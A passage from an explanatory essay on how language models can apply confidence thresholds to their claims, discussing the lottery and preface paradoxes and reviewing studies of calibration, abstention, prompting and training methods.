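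Kevin Korb objected that this principle would forbid almost every ordinary conclusion, because one can turn almost any uncertain question into a lottery. Suppose a parcel is 95% likely to arrive this week. We can divide the possible outcomes into 100 equally likely cases, with the parcel arriving this week in 95 and later in 5. Each case is 99% likely not to occur, but one of them must, so under collective defeat we cannot rule out any of them, including the five in which the parcel is late. Believing that the parcel will arrive this week would let us rule out those five, so Korb concluded that we cannot believe it either.

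Doerpmund thinks this argument fails. If we are justified in believing that the parcel will be on time, that belief already rules out the five late cases, so the conflict is only among the other 95. But this reply settles whether the parcel will be on time before it considers the finer cases. A program that applied collective defeat would need some rule for choosing where to start, so it might still face the problem of order.

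Hannes Leitgeb reaches the same result for the lottery in a different way. In *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014), he requires a person's beliefs, taken together, to keep a probability above 0.5 when the person learns anything compatible with them. Suppose the model believes only that ticket 1 will lose. It might then learn that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. This is compatible with its belief, since ticket 2 could be the winner, but it lowers the belief's probability from 0.95 to 0.5, so the belief fails the requirement. Any other uncertain belief about the draw fails for the same reason. It rules out some ticket and leaves another possible, and learning that one of those two won would lower its probability to 0.5, so the only stable belief is what the model knew at the start.

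The result depends on which possibilities the model distinguishes. If someone asks only about ticket 1, the model can divide the outcomes into "ticket 1 wins" and "ticket 1 loses". It then doesn't consider news about ticket 2, so its belief that ticket 1 will lose is stable at 0.95. Under Leitgeb's theory, the model can therefore say without qualification that ticket 1 will lose when asked about that ticket alone, but not in a discussion of all 20.

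| Rule | Ticket claims asserted | Probability that all are true | Consistent with one ticket winning? | Does the choice of tickets depend on order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-claim threshold | 20 | 0 | No | No |
| Per-claim, skipping contradictions | 19 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential threshold | 10 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Whole-answer threshold | 1 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes, or on an arbitrary pick |
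| Collective defeat | 0 | No claims | Yes | No |
| Stability theory | 0 | No claims | Yes | No |

Every rule in the table that allows some but not all ticket claims must treat identical tickets differently. Igor Douven and Timothy Williamson proved a general version of this in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox* (2006). They considered attempts to save the conjunction principle, by which anyone who accepts two claims must also accept that both are true. In most such attempts, a highly probable claim is acceptable unless it falls under an exception defined purely in terms of logic and probability.

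Renumbering the tickets in a fair lottery does not change its logic or probabilities. So if "ticket 7 will lose" is acceptable, the same claim about each of the other 19 tickets must be acceptable too, and the conjunction principle then yields a contradiction. The same problem arises for more complicated claims, because any uncertain claim about the draw rules out at least one ticket, and renumbering turns it into an equally acceptable claim that rules out any other ticket. A purely formal exception therefore has to exclude every uncertain claim about the lottery. The sequential threshold avoids this only because it depends on the order of the claims, which is not a matter of logic or probability.

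### The dispute over inconsistent beliefs

One can avoid all these difficulties by dropping the conjunction principle and accepting an inconsistent set of claims. Kyburg did this, and in *Probabilistic Acceptance* he argues that it is less alarming than it sounds. He distinguishes accepting a self-contradictory statement, such as "it is raining and it is not raining", from accepting several statements that cannot all be true. A self-contradictory statement can never pass a probability threshold, because its probability is zero. He thinks the second kind of inconsistency is common in any large database and in most people's beliefs.

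His best example is measurement. A scientist can be practically sure that any given measurement is accurate to within three standard deviations, and equally sure that at least one of a thousand measurements is not. (If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability of at least one such error is about 93%.) There is often no reason to reject one measurement rather than another, so the scientist can't follow the usual advice to find and remove the faulty one, and discarding all thousand would be absurd.

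In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so someone who accepts inconsistent claims has to limit what they infer from them. Kyburg does this by limiting the number of premises an inference can use. Whatever follows from a single accepted claim is at least as probable as that claim, so it passes the threshold too. With more premises, the guaranteed minimum probability is lower. At a threshold of 0.9, a conclusion has a probability of at least 0.8 if it rests on two accepted claims and at least 0.7 if it rests on three. With ten or more, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

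Other philosophers have defended inconsistent beliefs on different grounds. Richard Foley held that they can be rational as long as one does not use the whole set as evidence for something else. David Christensen argued in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) that logic constrains degrees of confidence, through the laws of probability, and that all-or-nothing beliefs do not separately have to be consistent.

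Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, in *Accuracy, Coherence, and Evidence* (2015), replaced consistency with a weaker requirement, under which a set of beliefs is defective if some alternative would be at least as accurate in every possible situation and more accurate in at least one. The exam scoring provides a version of this test. At t = 0.9, asserting all 20 ticket claims earns 10 points whichever ticket wins. Asserting only m of them earns an average of 0.5m points over the 20 possible draws. If m is less than 20, that average is below 10, so the shorter list must do worse in at least one draw. No shorter list is therefore guaranteed to score at least as well as the full list, even though the full list is certain to contain a falsehood. Rothschild (2020), in *Lockean Belief, Dutch Books, and Scoring Systems*, likewise characterizes the belief sets that a threshold produces by an accuracy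 score and, independently, by the bets a believer is disposed to make.

Defenders of the conjunction principle reply that reasoning consists largely of putting beliefs together. Leitgeb's *The Review Paradox* (2014) adds a problem about learning, which the lottery can illustrate. At a threshold of 0.9, Kyburg's reasoner believes that ticket 1 will lose and that ticket 2 will lose, but not that both will, since that probability is exactly 0.9 and does not exceed the threshold. An official then confirms that ticket 1 has lost. The probability that both lose rises to 18/19, or about 0.947, so the reasoner now believes it. Confirming something the reasoner already believed has produced a new belief, which Leitgeb considers a serious problem. A defender of thresholds can answer that the reasoner believed ticket 1 would lose with a probability of only 0.95, so becoming certain of it can reasonably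 change what else the reasoner believes.

The legal scholar Clermont (2023), in *Beliefs and Probabilities*, thinks both sides are trying to solve a problem that doesn't exist, because the preface paradox is "an illusion" that comes from confusing beliefs with probabilities. In his view, probabilities suit random events, such as coin tosses. Where the evidence is thin or conflicting, he prefers degrees of belief that need not sum to 1. Someone might believe a claim to degree 0.4 without disbelieving it to degree 0.6, because part of the belief stays uncommitted. Such beliefs combine by taking the minimum, so a set of claims is as believable as its weakest member. An author who believes every statement in a book can therefore believe the whole book. Clermont treats the same author's admission in the preface that there are probably mistakes as a bet about how a long series of checks would turn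 out, and he sees no conflict between that bet and believing the book.

He is right that an 80% chance based on airtight evidence is different from an 80% chance based on very little, and that the difference can't be seen from the number alone. The rule also describes a practice in American civil courts, where a plaintiff must prove each element of the claim, for instance that Dave was the culprit and that the culprit was negligent, but need not separately prove that all of them together are more likely than not. If two independent elements each have a probability of 2/3, their joint probability is only 4/9.

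But taking the minimum doesn't help with the biography. The minimum of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 is 0.80, which passes the threshold of 0.75, yet the three claims cannot all be true. An answer with 50 independent claims at 0.95 also passes, but if the confidences are calibrated, only about 8% of such answers are free of error. If a model's confidences are probabilities and not beliefs in Clermont's sense, his rule doesn't apply to them, and the paradoxes remain for any system that uses a probability threshold.

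Clermont concedes much of this. He says that the lottery involves only probabilities and that applying the conjunction principle to it is a mistake. He also comes close to the preface paradox when he allows that, in a book of a thousand propositions, the number of propositions is itself evidence of an error and could reduce belief in the whole book until disbelief outweighs it.

### From belief to assertion

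Most of this debate concerns what it is rational to believe, but a language model's answer consists of assertions, so some excuses for inconsistent beliefs don't apply. One, which Clermont attributes to the philosopher John Williams, is that a person may believe each of many things without being able to consider them all at once. But a written answer presents all its claims together, and the reader decides which to combine. A reader who needs the date of the director's appointment may calculate it from her birth year and her age at the time, without noticing that another sentence gives a different date.

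The philosopher Robert Stalnaker described an assertion as a proposal to add something to what speaker and listener both take for granted. If a listener accepts an inconsistent set of assertions, no possibility fits all of them. The listener then has to work out which assertion to take back, but usually knows less about the subject than the speaker. This seems a good reason to hold an answer to a stricter standard than a set of beliefs.

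Williamson has argued for a stricter standard, that one should assert only what one knows. One of his arguments is that it seems wrong to tell someone flatly that their lottery ticket did not win after the draw but before the result is announced, however large the lottery. By that standard a model should assert none of the 20 claims, and no threshold below 1 would be high enough. But this standard would also rule out much useful information that is only very probable, and a user who has asked for answers above 90% has agreed to accept some mistakes.

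The preface case is much easier to tolerate in an answer than the lottery case. If a model gives 50 details and adds that one or two are probably wrong, its assertions are inconsistent, but the reader can still use them. Because of the warning, the reader knows to check any detail that matters and not to rely on all 50 at once. If a model says that each of 20 tickets will lose and then that one will win, the last statement doesn't help the reader in this way. The model could instead say that each ticket has a 95% chance of losing, which is consistent and more informative.

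The risk of contradiction also depends on how many claims a reader combines. If the confidences are coherent, combining two or three claims that passed a threshold of 0.9 will not produce a contradiction. Only conclusions that depend on more than ten such claims carry that risk.

### Matching the rule to the output

Which rule is best depends on what a mistake does to the rest of the answer. This can be made precise by scoring the lottery answers in three ways, always with 1 point for success and a loss of 9 for failure. A grader might score every claim separately, or score claims in order and stop after the first false one, or give a single score to the whole answer. The expected scores are:

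| Answer | Every claim scored | Scoring stops at the first error | Whole answer scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims (per-claim) | **10** | 0.5 | −9 |
| 19 claims (skipping contradictions) | 9.5 | 0.95 | −8.5 |
| 10 claims (sequential) | 5 | **2.75** | −4 |
| 1 claim (whole-answer) | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| No claims | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each threshold does best under the scoring that matches it. The sequential threshold matches the scoring in the middle column, where a claim counts only if everything before it is true. Under that scoring, adding a claim raises the expected score exactly when its probability, given that the earlier claims are true, exceeds t.

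A per-claim threshold therefore suits output that people use one item at a time, such as answers to separate questions, entries in a database or a list of facts to look up. Gerhard Schurz, whom Clermont quotes, gives the example of handbooks that collect many well-confirmed facts. Readers rarely need every entry to be true at once, so it would be odd to withdraw all the facts because the handbook probably contains a mistake somewhere.

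A sequential threshold is the better choice for continuous text such as a biography or report, because readers will combine the claims. Developers should apply it to the best-supported claims first, even if those appear later in the text. Consistent claims can still be wrong, so in a 50-claim biography it may be worth telling the reader that some details are probably wrong.

A whole-answer threshold is appropriate when one mistake would ruin the answer, as in dosage instructions, a computer program, or a proof whose conclusion depends on every step. The model will then give short answers or often abstain, but a mostly correct answer would be of little use to the reader.

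Lists of alternatives need separate treatment. If a model is considering 20 equally likely diagnoses, a sequential threshold would make it rule out 10 of them because they came first on the list, and a doctor could easily mistake this for a medical finding. Here it is better to follow Pollock and Leitgeb and rule out none of the diagnoses, but still report their probabilities.

A per-claim threshold requires only the model's confidence in each claim. The sequential threshold also requires the probability that a claim is true if other claims are true, and the whole-answer threshold requires the probability that all the claims are true together.

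## Measuring confidence in each claim and getting the model to act on it

All of these rules need a confidence score for each claim, but a language model normally writes running text without scoring its claims or marking where each one begins and ends. A developer has to divide the text into claims, score each one and correct the scores against known facts. The developer must then either get the model to follow the threshold or apply it outside the model.

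### Dividing an answer into claims

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) divide long answers into "atomic" claims, each of which someone could check without reading the rest. "She took the post in 1950" would not qualify, because a reader has to know who she is and which post it was. They also require claims to be relevant to the question. Otherwise, a model rewarded for true claims could pad its answer with true but irrelevant statements.

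Claims have no single right size, and their size affects what passes a threshold. Suppose the birthplace, birth year and training in the sentence "She was born in Leeds in 1920 and trained as a chemist" each have a confidence of 0.9 and are independent. All three pass a threshold of 0.75 as separate claims, but the sentence as a single claim has a confidence of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so the model has to withhold all of it.

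Published figures depend on the unit in the same way. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* gives results for several models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The researchers scored each solution once by its final answer and once claim by claim, with GPT-5 judging the claims.

| Model | Correct: answers / claims | Calibration error: answers / claims | AUC: answers / claims |
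|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% / 89% | 0.431 / 0.130 | 0.699 / 0.719 |
| Qwen3-Max | 54% / 89% | 0.453 / 0.132 | 0.678 / 0.717 |
| o4-mini | 53% / 77% | 0.164 / 0.210 | 0.738 / 0.601 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 29% / 56% | 0.632 / 0.456 | 0.715 / 0.617 |

Calibration error is roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of items it gets right, so lower is better. AUC is the probability that a correct item has higher confidence than an incorrect one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

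Gemini's calibration error falls by more than two thirds when it is measured on claims instead of whole answers, but its AUC hardly changes. The error falls mostly because the claims are right more often, since a claim's accuracy barely depends on the confidence Gemini states for it. o4-mini's confidences separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but they are not much better than chance at separating right claims from wrong ones. A developer therefore can't infer much from good calibration on whole answers about how well a threshold will work on single claims.

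### Scoring a claim

The simplest test is to ask the model again and compare the two answers. Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, having models abstain when their answers disagreed. Their published scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but also reduced its correct answers from 49% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers fell less, from about 30% to 20%.

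That safeguard takes three calls to the model instead of one. It takes much more computation for a biography, because the developer has to generate whole new drafts and look for every claim in each of them. Ten extra drafts and 50 claims require 500 comparisons. A new draft may also omit a claim, neither supporting nor contradicting it, so the developer has to decide how to count omissions. And a false date that recurs in every draft will get a high confidence score.

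A method that takes less compute is to show the model its own claim and ask whether it is true. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, does this in a fresh conversation with two lettered options, "True" and "False", and records the probability the model gives each letter. Averaging over both orders of the options cancels out any preference for one letter. The result, called P(True), takes two short queries per answer but requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. For this reason, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, could not use them for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

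Unadjusted P(True) is also not a reliable probability. When Moon applied a threshold of 0.75 to it, the models scored 0.65 on average under the scoring that gives credit for abstaining, less than the 0.75 they would have earned by abstaining on every question. The questions all had short answers, so the test doesn't show how well P(True) works on the claims in a biography.

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This takes only a few extra words and works with any model, but many models give high numbers almost regardless of the question. On SimpleQA, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* reports an AUC of 0.838 for GPT-5's stated confidences and only 0.556 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so the method has to be tested on each model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and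 colleagues (2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions and found that stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the probabilities the models gave to the options.

The remaining method uses a *probe*, a small statistical model that reads information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe requires access to those activations and examples to train on, but adds very little computation per claim. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on activations from Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, at the point just before it answers. The probes explained 58% of the variation in the confidence derived from the model's option probabilities and 39% in its stated confidence. But the same activations only weakly predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUC of 0.59, so a probe can recover how confident a model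 is without showing whether that confidence is justified.

Some kinds of training produce a related signal as a by-product. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs, often uses a second network called a critic to predict the reward. In the BeyondAIME experiments, the critic's prediction at the end of a solution had the lowest calibration error of any method, at 0.061. It was much less useful for single steps. The prediction fell when a solution reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that caused it, because the critic was estimating the chance of eventual success rather than whether the current step was true.

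### What it means for a model to have a confidence

These methods can give different numbers for the same answer. In the four models that Kumaran and colleagues studied, the correlation between stated confidence and confidence derived from option probabilities was only about 0.3 to 0.4. It is therefore unclear which number, if any, is the model's own confidence.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Thomas Hofweber and colleagues (2024) propose tying a model's strength of belief to its probabilities for the next word, so that, roughly, a model believes a claim to the degree that it would assent to it. On this view, something like P(True) comes closest to the model's actual confidence, and a number the model states is a report of that confidence that may be wrong. They also argue that only some language models are required to have coherent beliefs.

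A threshold needs a number that matches how often claims are true, whether or not that number expresses a belief.

### Correcting the scores

A developer can get such a number by recalibrating the scores on claims already known to be true or false. If 70% of the claims that a model scored at about 0.95 were true, a new claim with that score gets a confidence of 0.70.

Kumaran and colleagues use temperature scaling to match a model's confidence to its accuracy. A model computes a raw score for each option and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant first, and a constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The researchers chose the constant that gave the best match on 1,000 separate questions, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o. In a simplified case with two options, a probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. Dividing the raw scores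 by 4.1 reduces the odds to 99^(1/4.1), or about 3.1 to 1. That is a probability of about 0.75, so an answer that looked almost certain would barely reach a threshold of 0.75.

Moon uses isotonic regression, which is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises. But both methods have the same limitation. If a model gives 0.95 to true and false claims alike, recalibration can only replace that score with the overall share of true claims. The new score is calibrated, but because every claim has the same score, a threshold will keep all of them or none. For this reason, Liu and Wang give more weight to AUC than to calibration error.

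### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The easiest way to apply a threshold would be to state it in the prompt. The studies described here tested this only on short answers, so "abstaining" means declining a whole question. They don't show that a model can apply a stated threshold separately to each claim in a biography.

Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with stated confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Models also scored higher when the prompt stated the scoring. With one point deducted per error, Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of questions when given no instructions and 1.5% when told never to abstain.

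These models respond to the instructions but don't follow the threshold accurately. All four would have scored higher at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 by always abstaining.

A rise in abstention may not be a response to the threshold. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four small open models, taken from three stages of training, and on several larger models. The prompts stated the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording, and half added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 short factual questions.

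| Model | Without the line: t = 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 | With the line: t = 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% / 20% / 19% | 93% / 91% / 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% / 70% / 68% | 97% / 97% / 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% / 4% / 3% | 82% / 76% / 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% / 17% / 19% | 63% / 66% / 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% / 16% / 14% | 38% / 40% / 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. The rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

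Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that follows the rule should never answer a question at a high threshold that it declined at a lower one, unless the instruction itself changes its confidence. On average, the 12 versions did this on 13.5% of questions, and one version did it on 40%.

The flat abstention rate with the extra line is harder to interpret. A model with less than 50% confidence in almost every answer would be right to decline nearly everything at all three thresholds, but when Moon recalibrated the models' P(True) scores, on average 46% of their answers had a confidence above 0.5, and 71% of those were correct. So the models declined many questions that they had a good chance of getting right. Abstention also barely changed in models such as Phi-4, which still answered most questions, so a lack of room to rise doesn't fully explain the flat rate.

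Changes in wording had larger effects than changes in the threshold. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Giving the models permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

One possible explanation is that the models don't know how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. Even with that information, the 12 versions averaged only 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Qwen3-14B did much better, at 0.46, but raising the threshold still hardly changed how often it answered questions on its own.

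Confidence plays a part in whether a model answers or abstains. Kumaran and colleagues first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions without the option to abstain, and recorded its confidence in each answer. When they then allowed it to abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those on which its earlier confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or subject matter did. With no confidence threshold in the prompt, GPT-4o behaved as if it had one of about 77%, although the change from abstaining to answering was gradual.

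They also tested whether confidence causally affects abstention, using Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between its activations on high- and low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations on new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest setting towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence. Most of the effect came through changes in the model's confidence in the options, and a smaller part came from a change in how it turned confidence into a decision.

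Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. Ignoring a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately

$$T_{50} \approx 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6,$$

with both quantities in percent. If GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46%. At 95% confidence, the corresponding threshold was about 73%. DeepSeek weighed its confidence against the threshold almost one for one, while Gemma gave its confidence too little weight.

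The wording of the prompt also mattered. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. The results for Gemma therefore show how it can behave with a favourable prompt, and may not hold for a user's own wording.

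These experiments suggest that models use something like confidence when they abstain, and that larger models respond to a stated threshold more than small ones do. But the number in the prompt doesn't reliably set the confidence level at which they answer.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can avoid this problem by letting the model answer every question and having a separate program remove the answers whose confidence is below the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers that remain. Moon tried this with recalibrated P(True) and compared it with the prompt containing the extra line.

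| Threshold | Share answered: prompt / program | Accuracy of answers: prompt / program | Program's advantage in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 0.067 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | 0.006 |

The scores again include credit for abstaining. The program has a clear advantage at a threshold of 0.5, where it answers many more questions with accuracy well above the threshold. At 0.75 the difference is too small to distinguish from zero, and at 0.9 both methods score almost the same as abstaining on every question.

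These results come from favourable conditions, because Moon recalibrated the confidence scores on questions from the same collections as the test. He also recalibrated them on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied them to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. At a threshold of 0.75, the program then answered 29% of the questions and did worse than it would have by abstaining on every question. It also scored 0.071 below the prompt with the extra line. A confidence score that corresponded to 80% accuracy on trivia presumably corresponded to lower accuracy on obscure facts, so the program let too many answers through.

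In the other direction, with scores recalibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the error was on the side of caution, and the program beat the prompt by 0.104 at a threshold of 0.5. But a developer can't count on the error being cautious. Someone who recalibrates confidences on biographies of famous people and then asks about the director of a small institute could easily repeat the earlier failure.

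Recalibration also needs enough labelled examples. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, the program averaged −0.042 points per question with 100 examples and +0.023 with 200, on a scale where abstaining scores zero. Using all 2,540 examples raised the average only to +0.036.

### Better prompts

In I-CALM, a prompting method from Zong and colleagues, the prompt requests the model's confidence, states the score for each outcome and adds five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when p is above 0.7.

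They tested three models on PopQA's short questions. After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess, to see whether it had declined the right questions. The results for GPT-5 mini were:

| Method | Share answered | Wrong among those answered | Average score under the announced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 97% | 53.3% | −0.05 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 0.45 |
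| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 0.34 |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. I-CALM scores much higher than the question alone, but lower than the 0.40 a model would earn by always abstaining. Of the answers given under I-CALM, 64.5% were correct, which is below the 70% that the scoring requires. The plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain scored best.

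That instruction was much less useful for the other models. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions when given it. Across the three models, I-CALM was 28.7% better than the strongest comparable method at declining wrong answers while keeping right ones. Zong and colleagues also found that the announced reward for abstaining influenced the models' choices most. This fits Moon's result if models respond mainly to whether a prompt presents abstention as worthwhile, and not to the exact number it gives.

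### Training on thresholds and on confidence

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* describes an unsuccessful attempt to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to obey a stated threshold. The researchers picked a random threshold for each mathematics problem, stated it in the prompt and used the penalty scoring as the reward. The model's refusal rate hardly depended on the threshold, and the model often refused even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Scaled-down scores like those He and colleagues use might have worked better.

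They had more success training the model to state its confidence and leaving the comparison with t to a program. The reward for a stated confidence p is the average score the program would earn over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Let v be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. On the scale from −1 to +1, the program earns 2v − 1 at thresholds below p, where it gives the answer, and 2t − 1 at thresholds above p, where it abstains. The average is

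$$\int_0^p (2v-1)\,dt+\int_p^1(2t-1)\,dt \;=\; 2vp-p^2.$$

If the model reports confidence p in an answer whose real chance of being correct is q, its expected reward is 2qp − p², which equals q² − (p − q)². This is highest when p = q, so the model does best by reporting its real chance of being right. The maximum is q², which rises with q, so the same reward also encourages correct answers.

On BeyondAIME, this training raised the AUC of Qwen3-4B's confidences from 0.715 to 0.902 and reduced their calibration error from 0.632 to 0.177. Its accuracy rose from 29% to about 40%, slightly above the 36% that ordinary reinforcement learning produced. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, but its stated confidences had an AUC of only 0.706. (The comparison favours the small model, which had training for this task while GPT-5 had only a prompt.)

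Some of the improvement carried over to SimpleQA, where the model became better at recognizing what it didn't know, although the training had used only mathematics. Its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459 and its AUC rose from 0.561 to 0.704. The model still got only about 6% of the questions right, and its calibration error was far above GPT-5's 0.098.

The researchers then asked the model for a separate confidence in each claim of its solution. They knew only whether the final answer was correct, so they had to combine these confidences into one before computing the reward. Multiplying them can give a sensible confidence for the whole solution even when the separate confidences are much too high. For example, if a wrong solution has ten claims at 0.8 each, the product is 0.11. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to identify its weakest claim. This worked better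 for individual claims, with an AUC of 0.788, against 0.741 for the product and 0.617 before training, but the product worked better for whole answers. The resulting system highlights doubtful claims instead of deleting them, because later steps in a solution may depend on them.

Moon's training experiments on short factual questions show how fragile such results can be. He trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds did answer more at lower thresholds, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" made both versions answer over 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75.

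Training OLMo 3 to state its confidence failed as well. In two of three runs, the model stated 29% confidence for nearly every answer. The same methods worked better on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the failure may be specific to OLMo 3 or to the way it was trained.

### Confidence in the claims of a long answer

Of these training studies, only Liu and Wang's deals with long factual answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to think through a question, list its claims with a confidence for each, and write an answer from the claims that pass a threshold. To produce training data, they checked the claims against evidence from web searches and had a larger model correct the confidences. Supported claims received confidences above 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5, and unsupported ones close to 0.

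They then trained the model in separate stages. They first taught it to produce relevant, checkable claims. Next, they showed it pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidences, and trained it to prefer the better-calibrated output. They waited until after this step to reward it for making true claims, and they kept this reward from affecting the words and numbers that expressed confidence.

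In the last stage, each true claim earned 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points and each false one lost 0.6. This is the scaled-down penalty scoring described earlier, applied to single claims with a threshold of 0.6. Training had therefore taught the model an approximate threshold before a program applied one to the finished list.

The separate stages mattered. When Liu and Wang rewarded truth and calibration together, the model made more true claims and learned that high confidence was usually rewarded. About 95% of its confidence scores were above 0.9, whether the claims were true or not. Giving more weight to false claims helped only slightly. Part of the problem was that the method compared whole outputs with different claims, so differences in how many claims were true obscured differences in calibration. Using pairs with identical claims fixed this.

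The share of true claims rose on all three main benchmarks:

| Test | Original model: true claims | After training: true claims | AUC: original / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 74.5% | 90.2% | 0.591 / 0.669 |
| Biography | 45.7% | 65.9% | 0.691 / 0.676 |

The trained model reached 84.4% on the third, FactBench, and its AUC rose from 0.541 to 0.667. Comparisons with other methods need some care, because the trained model lists its own claims while a separate program extracts them from the other models' answers. Dividing the same text differently can change the score, as the earlier example showed.

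For biographies, the training made the model's claims more accurate but did not improve its ability to tell true claims from false ones. The AUC fell slightly, and the calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's better calibration to its low accuracy and uniformly low confidence. The trained model's confidences are still not good enough for a strict threshold, because an AUC of 0.676 means that when a true claim is paired with a false one, the false one gets the higher confidence about a third of the time.

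The training also checks each claim against the evidence separately, so a model can still give high confidence to a birth year, an appointment date and an age that cannot all be right.

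## Making the confidences agree with one another

Recalibration cannot fix the biography because it adjusts each score separately, without checking the birth year against the age. A developer can find the inconsistency only by asking the model several related questions and comparing the answers.

### Why calibration is not enough

We have already seen a calibrated model give 0.9 to both a claim and its negation, because eight other claims made up for the error. Asking about every claim in both forms doesn't rule this out. Suppose a developer asks a model about five claims and their negations, in separate conversations, and gets these confidences:

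| Pairs | Confidence in the true statement | Confidence in the false one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| One | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| One | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Suppose a model assigns confidences to five claims and their negations. Five of these ten statements get 0.8, and four of those are true. The other five get 0.2, and one of those is true. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its confidences in a claim and its negation sum to 1 on average. But one claim and its negation both get 0.8, so at a threshold of 0.75 the model asserts both.

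Recalibration would not help, since it gives every statement scored 0.8 the same new score. To bring the pair that sums to 1.6 down to 1, it would have to change every 0.8 to 0.5, which would spoil the three good pairs. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites work by Krish Matta and colleagues in which methods that reduced calibration error could leave this kind of incoherence unchanged.

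### Five checks

Each check below tests a condition that any coherent set of confidences meets. They run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) |
| Mutually exclusive alternatives | Probabilities sum to at most 1, or exactly 1 if one alternative must be true |
| Conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) |
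| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |

Negation takes one extra question per claim, which a program can write by adding "not". A paraphrase also takes one, but someone has to check that the meaning hasn't changed. Alternatives require a list of rival answers and a question about each. Conjunctions involve pairs of claims, and an answer with 50 claims has 1,225 pairs. The conditional check adds a question in which the model has to suppose something is true.

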